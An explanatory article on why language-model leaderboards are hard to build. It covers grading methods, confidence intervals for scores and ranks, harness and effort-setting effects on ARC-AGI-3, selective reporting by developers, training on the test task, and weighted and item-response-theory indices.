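# Why it is hard to rank frontier language models automatically

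## What does it mean to rank language models?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text a user gives it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models several times a year, and the most capable at any given time are called frontier models. A ranking orders a set of models from best to worst. Buyers use rankings to choose a model, developers to decide which version to release, and researchers and governments to track how fast the field is advancing.

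Most rankings are based on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by one or more scores. A ranking is automatic if no person has to judge the individual answers. This is close to the definition in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union.

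### The four steps of an evaluation

To rank language models, someone chooses the tasks, runs the models on them, grades the outputs, and combines the grades into a ranking. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the same work into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Grading is listed as a separate step here because most of the trouble with automatic ranking starts there.

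The choice of tasks is largely a human decision. A ranking for medical advice needs different test items from a ranking for programming, and computation cannot determine which ranking a reader wants. Language models can help by writing new items, and statistical methods can select the items that best distinguish the models being ranked. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that grading by machine creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can easily score, rather than the ability the evaluators wanted to measure.

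Running the models takes almost no human labour once the settings are in place. A harness (the software, prompts, tools and limits with which a model runs on a test) sends each item to the model and stores the reply. The expense is computing. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models on tasks that take many actions, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

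*Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, describes three ways to grade answers automatically. For GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, a short script finds the chosen letter in the model's reply and compares it with the stored answer. For SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, a test suite runs the model's code. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, a second language model extracts the answer and checks whether it is correct.

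A computer can combine the grades, but someone has to decide whether a point in mathematics is worth as much as a point in writing.

### Where ground truth comes from

Ground truth is the score an output deserves by the standard the evaluators intend to apply. It is introduced at the grading step, and there are four main kinds.

An answer key is a stored list of reference answers. Experts write it once, and a script can then use it to grade any number of models at almost no cost. This works when a question has a short answer that informed people agree on. However, a key may contain errors, in which case a model can lose a point for a correct answer.

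A program can check some results without a reference answer. For example, it can run tests on code or verify a formal proof. Many different programs can pass the same tests, so a coding task can be much more open-ended than a multiple-choice question. However, a test suite covers only the cases its author thought of.

Much useful work has neither an answer key nor a checking program, so an expert has to grade it. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* gives two examples from a colleague's job: rebuilding the interactive web interface of a complex economic model, and analysing a dataset and writing a publishable article about it. Expert graders often work from a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each score.

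User preference is the fourth kind. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models, vote for the better reply, and only then learn which models they were. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Votes are ground truth if the standard is what users like, which may differ from what is correct. The paper also compares LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, a version of it trained further on conversations. LLaMA models did respectably on conventional benchmarks, but people often did not prefer their answers to open questions. A benchmark ranking and a preference ranking can therefore disagree even when each is accurate by its own standard.

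A model judge is a language model that grades or compares the outputs of models as a substitute for one of these four kinds. Its grades are not authoritative in themselves, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check them against human judgments on a representative sample.

### Right order, wrong scores

Grading doesn't have to be as accurate to rank models as it does to score them. Suppose three models deserve 60, 70 and 80 points, and a lenient grader gives each 10 points too many. All three scores are wrong, but the ranking is right because an equal error in every score doesn't change the differences between them.

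A grader can also score models accurately and still rank them wrongly. Suppose two models deserve 80.4 and 80.0, and the grader gives them 80.1 and 80.3. Neither score is off by more than 0.3 points, which would be excellent accuracy for most purposes, but the grader puts the weaker model first. The ranking depends on how the grader's error differs from model to model, and how large that difference is relative to the gap between the models.

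*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models on summarising legal texts under three versions of the prompt. More specific prompts raised scores across the board, so each model's score depended on the wording. The top and bottom groups stayed apart in all three rankings, and models changed places mostly in the middle, where scores were close. Any of the three rankings would serve a buyer who only wants one of the better models, but a buyer who needs to know whether a model meets a fixed standard of quality needs accurate scores.

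### How much of a lead is luck

Even with a perfect grader, one source of error remains, because a benchmark includes only some of the questions it could have included. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats these questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions and gives the formulas that follow.

For example, models A and B might score 80% and 82% on 500 items. The standard error of a score, the typical size of the error due to random sampling of items, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of items. This is about 1.8 percentage points for A and 1.7 for B. If each model had answered a separate sample of 500 items, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval for B's true lead, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured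 gap, would then run from −2.9 to +6.9 points.

Both models usually answer the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose both are right on 380 of the 500 and both are wrong on 70. On the remaining 50, or 10%, only one model is right, B on 30 and A on 20. Only those 50 items carry information about which model is better. The standard error of the gap falls to √((0.10 − 0.02²)/500), about 1.4 points, and the interval shrinks to between −0.8 and +4.8, which still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 50 times gives a split at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about one time in five, so this evidence doesn't establish B's lead either.

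Miller calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a 3-point gap four times out of five. Detecting the 2-point gap between models A and B would take nearly 2,000 by the same formula.

Test questions that come in groups provide less information than their number suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages of text, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gives.

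Models also add noise because they usually pick their words partly at random. Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on training language models, reports results from 14 models run three times each. The standard deviation between runs was 0.22 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 1.48 on GPQA. His rule of thumb is that a gap of about one point between the scores in two companies' press releases is noise. Epoch AI found that a single model's average score on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% under different prompts and settings. These differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when the settings stayed the same. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions.

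Whether the choice of questions counts as noise depends on what the ranking is meant to measure. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most leaderboard readers want to know generalized accuracy, because they will ask their own questions.

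### From pairwise votes to scores

Votes between two answers need another method, because a vote gives no score to either model, only a winner. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the results of pairwise comparisons into one strength score per model:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

Here s_i and s_j are the strengths of models i and j. If the strengths are equal, the formula gives a win rate of 50%. A gap of 0.4 gives the stronger model a win rate of about 60%. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale from chess, which is the same formula with the strengths multiplied by about 174, so a gap of 0.4 is about 70 Elo points. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Two models can get scores that can be compared even if voters never compared them directly, as long as a chain of matchups with other models connects them.

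Only the differences between strengths have meaning. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) notes that adding the same number to every score changes no predicted vote. The formula also assumes that a single number per model is enough. Under this assumption, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A has to beat C about 69% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. In a set of about 55,000 votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues found that the estimated order of five models changed with the length of the user's question, and that for long questions the data no longer supported a definite order among several of them.

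### Confidence intervals for ranks

A rank needs an error bar as much as a score does, but it can't be taken directly from the score's error bar. A tiny change in score may leave a rank unchanged or move it by five places, depending on how close the nearby scores are. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build an interval for each model's rank from pairwise tests. They count how many other models are significantly better and how many are significantly worse, correcting for the large number of tests. Among 15 models, one with three significantly better models and nine significantly worse ones can be fourth at best and sixth at worst, so its rank interval is 4 to 6.

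They applied this to the answers of 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions from each, and 100 wordings of the prompt, which makes 570,000 graded answers per model. When they treated every answer as an independent observation, each model's interval covered exactly one rank, so the whole leaderboard looked certain. Then they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, which is the right choice for estimating how the models would do on a new subject. The average scores stayed the same, but the intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. Prompt wording mattered much less than subject. When they treated the wordings as the sample, the ranks again looked nearly exact, even with only 57 wordings.

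A difference between models can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted differences of less than 2 percentage points as ties, the rank intervals overlapped whichever way they defined the sample. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, at least 14 of the 15 models could have belonged in the top three.

Rankings based on human votes are similarly uncertain. A second paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), computed rank intervals for 45 models from a public set of about 140,000 votes. First place was secure, but the model in second place could have been anywhere from second to seventh, and the model in eleventh anywhere from ninth to twentieth. The models in second and seventh place were 13 Elo points apart, which means the higher-ranked one would be expected to win about 52% of the time. Reducing the margin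 of error on a win rate to two percentage points takes about 2,400 votes directly comparing the two models. The paper also tested the bootstrap, a popular shortcut that recomputes the ranking many times from random resamples of the data. In simulations where some models were truly tied, the bootstrap's intervals contained the true rank only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the method based on pairs.

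### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Researchers test an automatic ranking by comparing it with one from a more trusted source. Two common measures of agreement, Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho, run from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A version called tau-b allows for ties. Spearman's rho is the correlation between the two lists of rank numbers, and it penalises large differences in a model's rank more heavily than tau does.

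If the top two of five models swap places, one of the ten pairs is reversed, so tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. If the first model drops to last place instead, four pairs are reversed, so tau is 0.2 and rho is 0.

Published tau-b values vary widely. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared tests written in smaller European languages with translations of MMLU into the same languages, and found a tau-b of 0.87 to 0.89 across 29 models for the three best-matched tests. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found far less agreement between two cybersecurity benchmarks that ranked the same 10 models on what should have been the same skills. Tau-b was 0.29 for rating the severity of software vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers, so the benchmarks ordered only about two in three pairs of models the same way. They also had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers.

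There is no set value of rho above which two rankings count as agreeing. *SHELF* (2026), a study of models that turn text into numbers for search, set its threshold at 0.6 in advance, which is lenient for choosing between the top two models. A high rho can also depend on a few items. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict what follows when a company changes something. Its ranking of 12 models had a rho of 0.92 with their ranking on real changes, but this fell to 0.73 when two cases from US banks were left out.

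Both measures also depend on which models are in the list. Strong models tend to beat weak ones on almost any test, so a list that mixes the two easily gets a high value. Reversing the top five models in a list of 29 and leaving the other 24 in place still gives a tau of 0.95 and a rho of 0.99.

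## Why is there no leaderboard that everyone accepts?

Two testers can rank the same models in opposite orders even when they use the same benchmark. This happened in November 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard harness, almost 9 points more than Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). But Astra leads on ARC Prize's *Results* page, with 100% to Fable's 97.72%. The page doesn't list the harness for either score, but Fable's is so far above its standard score that it presumably comes from an adapted harness too.

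If so, the adapted harness added about 30 points to Astra's score and 19 to Fable's. If it had added the same number to both, their order would not have changed. The choice of harness distorts comparisons across developers most, because models from different developers can lose very different amounts under the same harness. Two models from one developer usually run through the same interface and have similar training, so a harness that suits one badly tends to suit the other badly too.

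### What the harness changes

In ARC-AGI-3 a model receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with a human baseline, which is the median for people who completed that level. To score 100%, a model must complete every level in no more actions than the baseline.

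A model can't learn over hundreds of moves unless it remembers what it has worked out, and the harness controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that keeps the reasoning and summarises old messages instead of dropping them (OpenAI calls this compaction). On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text.

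A research harness called Schema raised the score much further. It has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.35% on the public games with the same underlying model, Sol. Their procedure is generous, because they gave any game that scored below 80 a second run at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. But the second runs are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 13% to 95%.

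A leaderboard that mixes harnesses can also exaggerate progress. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. But the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a gain of 55 points, and the other 37 came from the change of harness.

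Programming benchmarks show smaller effects of the same kind. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

### Effort, token limits and tools

Most frontier models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels in both harnesses:

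| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort affected scores a great deal in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapted one. More effort didn't always help. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. In each harness, the run at maximum effort cost the least and the run without reasoning cost the most, probably because a model that plans badly needs more moves.

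Testers don't always use the same effort level for every model. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at high effort, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that the testing window was too short to try any other level. The previous record was Sol's 7.8%, at maximum effort. The effort level can also decide which model ranks first on a leaderboard. On the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 leads at maximum effort, but one level lower it ties with its rivals at 62, Mowshowitz notes.

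Token limits have a similar effect. A token is a word or piece of a word, and testers or hosting companies cap how many a model can produce in one reply. A model that hits the limit before giving its final answer usually gets no credit, so a low limit penalises models that reason at length. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond's science questions, so Epoch AI had to leave out several hosting companies with lower limits.

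Access to tools changes what a test measures. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code or search the web, partly because a search could leak its unpublished games. In a separate trial, it let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then one for combat, then one to predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats such a result as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare it with human scores because the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. With web access, a model may also find the benchmark's own data online, so testers have to keep updating a list of blocked sites.

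### Lost answers and failed requests

The script that extracts a model's answer can miss a correct one. For example, a script that looks only for "Answer: B" would mark "The correct option is (B)" as wrong. Epoch AI compared four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond. Two tell the model to end with the word "Answer" and a letter, one asks for the letter without fixing the wording, and one only asks the model to think step by step. Their default randomness settings range from none to fairly high. These differences have little effect on current models' scores on a simple test like GPQA-Diamond, and the scores developers report on it match those of independent testers. The risk is greater when a test needs a second language model. Tau-bench, a customer service test, uses one to play the customer, and the choice of that model can change the score considerably.

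Requests can also fail before there is anything to grade. Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. When a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are public, many companies can host it. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the hosting company, and the scores differed for every model. Some hosts rejected requests because they received too many, and some returned empty or truncated replies. In one case the effort setting never reached the host, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI tried a failed request up to three times here before marking the item wrong, though for its own published scores it normally retries until no errors remain. Hosts were noticeably worse at running new models, which readers most want to see ranked, than established ones.

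A model's score can also depend on which of its developer's APIs the tester uses. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own API and the common format that many testers use.

Testers have to decide how to treat items that never ran. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* counts unfinished tasks as wrong. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A model that solves 70% of 477 problems would score 66.8% if the other 23 counted as failures, and many leads on leaderboards are smaller than that 3.2-point difference.

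### Scores that developers choose to report

Developers choose which of their own scores to publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score", in a sentence that doesn't mention the harness. ARC Prize published a lower score of 62.7% the same day, and the news site The Next Web responded with *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

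The choice of benchmarks matters as much as the choice of settings. The launch charts for GPT-6.2 covered nine benchmarks, one of them internal to OpenAI, and some charts showed only OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz describes the charts as somewhat selected to favour the company. In most of them, OpenAI's best scores were similar to Anthropic's, but its models reached a given score at a much lower price.

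A developer can report every number correctly and still give a misleading picture. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's combined index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, Astra had 164 points and Fable 5.1 had 167. OpenAI could truthfully show Astra in the lead by charting only the mathematics results, and Anthropic could do the same for Fable with the software engineering results.

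### A standard harness or a tuned one

Epoch AI describes why it is hard for everyone to agree on one harness. A standard harness, such as mini-SWE-agent for programming, makes models easier to compare. But testers who want to find out what the best models can do need the leading products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, which their makers have tuned to particular models. Tuning takes engineering work and makes results harder to reproduce. It can also turn into hill-climbing, in which developers adjust the harness until the score on one test rises, whether or not the model does better elsewhere.

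OpenAI argues for the tuned harness. It trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures conditions most users never encounter. ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, a news site. Part of the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of API that lacked features Claude's API already had. If so, the same rules would have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

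OpenAI is right that a standard harness isn't neutral. Fable's lead of 79% to 70.3% could mean that it is better at working out unfamiliar games, or only that it depends less on seeing its earlier reasoning. But the tuned harness doesn't show which model is better either. Several models now score above 97%, so the differences between them are small, and ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average, so a two-point lead may be luck. It's also unclear how anyone would ensure that every developer's harness was tuned equally well.

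ARC Prize decided in September 2026 to report both scores and label them. One shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. This is probably the fairest solution, but it produces two rankings, and a buyer still has to choose between them. It also works only if the scores are always published with their labels, and ARC Prize's own summary table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column that doesn't specify the harness.

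### Most models never take the same tests

Even if everyone agreed on settings, most of the comparisons would still be missing. A model family contains several sizes and versions, each with its own effort settings. OpenAI released GPT-6 as three models, Astra, Sol and Luna. If all three have the six effort levels that ARC Prize tested for Astra, this one release adds 18 entries to a ranking, or 36 with two harnesses. Anthropic sells four lines of model, from Haiku for simple high-volume work up to Fable for the hardest projects. According to Mowshowitz's summary, it advises customers to use Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and to consider a bigger model before raising the effort to the maximum. Customers therefore choose between combinations of model and effort, and a ranking with one row per model leaves most of those combinations out.

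The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of entries. With n entries there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 entries make 19,900. One benchmark can be used to compare all of them if every entry takes it, but that rarely happens. ARC Prize's table of results lists 38 releases from June to November 2026, and only 19 of them have a score on ARC-AGI-3. Those 19 make 171 of the 703 possible pairs, so when half the models take a test, only about a quarter of the pairs can be compared on it. The missing models include strong ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

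The gaps exist partly because runs are expensive. The cheapest of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost $17,332, and 200 entries at that price would cost about $3.5 million for a single benchmark. Most models are cheaper to run, but ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded. ARC Prize also limits how many models it tests to keep its unpublished games secret, because each test sends them to an outside company's servers. It does this even though it requires the companies not to keep the data. Some runs also time out, more often at high effort, and ARC Prize may then publish no score for that effort level.

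New models, cheap models and models from small developers are less likely to have a full set of scores. If testers average whatever scores exist, a model given only easy tests will look better than one given hard tests. Some statistical methods estimate the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, but they work only if the tests have enough models in common.

### Training on the test task

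Even when two models are tested under identical settings, one may have been better prepared for the test. If a developer trains a model on the actual test questions, the model can memorise the answers, and most people would call that cheating. A developer can also train on the test task, which means using many questions similar to those expected on the test but never the test questions themselves. A model trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions may outscore one that has as much scientific knowledge but less of this training.

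Training a model on the kinds of questions a benchmark uses is legitimate, since a developer who wants a model to be good at science questions should train it on science questions. But it makes rankings harder to interpret, because the reader can't tell how much of a lead comes from general ability and how much from practice with one format. Keeping the questions secret helps prevent memorisation, but developers can still train models on similar questions. ARC Prize, for example, compares scores on public and unpublished games to check whether models have been fitted to the public ones. Practice on home-made games of the same type could raise both scores, so the comparison might not reveal it.

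In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt compared more than 50 models with public weights. Among models trained with the same amount of computing, those released after November 2023 did better than older ones on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant examples before the test, and the advantage of the newer models largely disappeared. This suggests that much of the advantage came from better preparation for these kinds of question.

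*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) proposes setting aside some of each benchmark's examples and training every model on them before running the test. The study covered 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Without the extra training, different benchmarks often ranked the models in different orders, even when they were supposed to test similar skills. With it, agreement improved across all the benchmarks and became almost perfect within a single model family. A single number per model then accounted for most of the pattern in the scores. If that holds more widely, much of the disagreement between leaderboards reflects unequal preparation rather than real differences in what the models are good at.

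The method is hard to use where it would matter most. The tester has to train every model, but developers of closed frontier models don't release the weights. Some sell a training service, but the tester can't check that these services all train models the same way. The benchmark also needs spare examples for training, which is a problem for a test as small as GPQA-Diamond. Extra training would defeat the purpose of ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to test how a model copes with games it has never seen.

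The method is also less useful to most buyers, who want to know how well a model does as it comes, with the developer's training as part of the product. It ranks models by how well they do after the same preparation, which helps a company that plans to train a model further on its own data.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard and what replaced it

The Open LLM Leaderboard was the most ambitious attempt to compare models under the same conditions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets, started it in 2023. Anyone could submit a model with public weights, and Hugging Face ran all the tests itself. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Sayed and Schuldt, 2025) describes the aim as testing every model with exactly the same setup, down to the order of the questions. This removed many of the problems above, because there was one harness and one tester, and developers couldn't choose which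 scores to publish.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard didn't remove the incentive to train for the test. Models also improved until some of its benchmarks were too easy to show which models were better, and in 2024 Hugging Face replaced the whole set with harder ones. It closed the leaderboard in March 2025, after testing more than 13,000 models. The team said the benchmarks were falling behind what models could do, and that the leaderboard could push people to optimise for the wrong things. The leaderboard had also never covered the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were usually the strongest.

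No single ranking has taken its place. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI each publish an index that combines many benchmarks, Arena ranks models by user votes, and ARC Prize and other groups maintain leaderboards for their own tests. Stanford University runs a set of leaderboards called HELM, and its researchers choose which models to include. Sayed and Schuldt warn that closed leaderboards of this kind make it hard for smaller laboratories to get recognition. ARC Prize sets a similar barrier by requiring a commercial API to earn more than $10 million a month to qualify for its verified leaderboard, on the theory that a company with that many customers needs a model that is good at more than tests. Smaller developers can post on a community leaderboard, but ARC Prize doesn't normally check those scores.

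The organisations that publish rankings also depend on the companies they rank, at least for access to unreleased models. ARC Prize accepts and discloses donations from AI laboratories. Its policy gives donors no influence over what it tests or when it publishes.

A model can take first place on one of these lists and still not be good enough for a particular job. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of Epoch AI's index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither they nor four other models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees when tested on tasks from its own work. *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) argues that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how anyone can build meaningful tests of the most capable models.

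## Can scores from many benchmarks be combined into one ranking?

No single benchmark covers everything people want from a language model, so several organisations combine many benchmarks into one score. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average, in which every model takes the same tests and each test counts for a fixed share of the total. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks.

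### A weighted average of nine tests

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (version 5.0.1, November 2026) covers nine evaluations in four categories, each of which counts for 25% of the total score.

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects with thousands of source files |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across simulated office apps |
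| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Jobs on a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific work on the command line |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers |
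| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 difficult questions on reasoning and knowledge |

An average only makes sense if all the results are on the same scale. Eight of the evaluations already give percentages. AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, based partly on pairwise comparisons by a panel of model judges, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 then counts as 50%, and a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 5 points on AA-Briefcase and 0.75 points on the index. The divisor acts as a second, less visible weight, since dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead count twice as much.

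How much a test affects the ranking also depends on how far apart the scores are. When Artificial Analysis (2026) added GDP.pdf in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% on it and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. That 7-point gap shifted the difference between their index scores by 0.7 points at the test's original weight of 10%, and would shift it by 0.35 points at the present weight of 5%. A test on which every leading model scores about 95% hardly affects their order, whatever its weight.

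### How weights can reverse two models

Raschka (2026) maintains a gallery of language model architectures that includes each model's score in the four categories. Mistral Large 4 scores much higher in knowledge work than in science. The table compares it with an invented model whose scores are more even. The last two columns use the equal weights of version 5 and the weights of version 4.1, which were 34% for the category now called knowledge work, 24% each for coding and science, and 18% for general.

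| Model | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Equal weights | v4.1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 40.6 | 18.9 | 13.0 | 31.7 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
| Invented rival | 30.0 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 26.6 |

The rival model ranks higher under equal weights and lower under the older weights, even though its scores and the other model's are the same in both cases. Both sets of weights are reasonable, and Artificial Analysis has used both within a year.

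A model that led in all four categories would rank first under any weights, but when two models each lead in at least one category, the choice of weights can put either one ahead. Readers can therefore learn more from checking whether the leader is ahead in every category than from the first decimal place of the total.

### An index that keeps changing

Artificial Analysis launched version 4.0 in January 2026 with equal weights for its four categories. It replaced three older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, as The Decoder reported. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) raised the weight of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions to finish a job. It also removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the best models. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. Version 5.0 returned to equal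 weights in October. Version 4.0 included none of the nine current evaluations in their present form.

Even a small update can change a score. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The September updates had larger effects. Claude Opus 5 fell from 63 in August to 51 on version 4.3, which came out that month. Fable 5.1 led Astra on version 4.2, but they tied at 53 after version 4.3 replaced two tests.

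Artificial Analysis held back changes to its index during several major model launches to keep it stable, then decided that frontier models were improving too fast to wait. The tests in an index have to be replaced as they become too easy, but frequent changes make it impossible to measure how much better this year's models are than last year's.

A weighted average also needs a result from every model on every test, and that work has to be repeated for each new version of the average. Of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis on 2 November 2026, but only 15 had an overall score for version 5.0 of its weighted average.

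### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory can compare models that have taken different tests. It comes from educational testing, where students who sat different exams may compete for the same places. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to language models, and Epoch AI based the ECI on their work. The formula is

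score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score flattens towards 0% for much weaker models and 100% for much stronger ones. The formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a benchmark in place of the second model, plus a slope, α_b, that controls how quickly scores rise with ability.

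Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, an easy one with difficulty 0 and a hard one with difficulty 2. Model X scores 73% on the easy benchmark. Since σ(1) is 0.73, X has an ability of 1. Model Y scores 50% on the hard one, so its ability is 2. The formula therefore ranks Y above X, even though Y scored lower and the two never took the same test. It also predicts that if they swapped tests, X would score about 27% on the hard benchmark and Y about 88% on the easy one.

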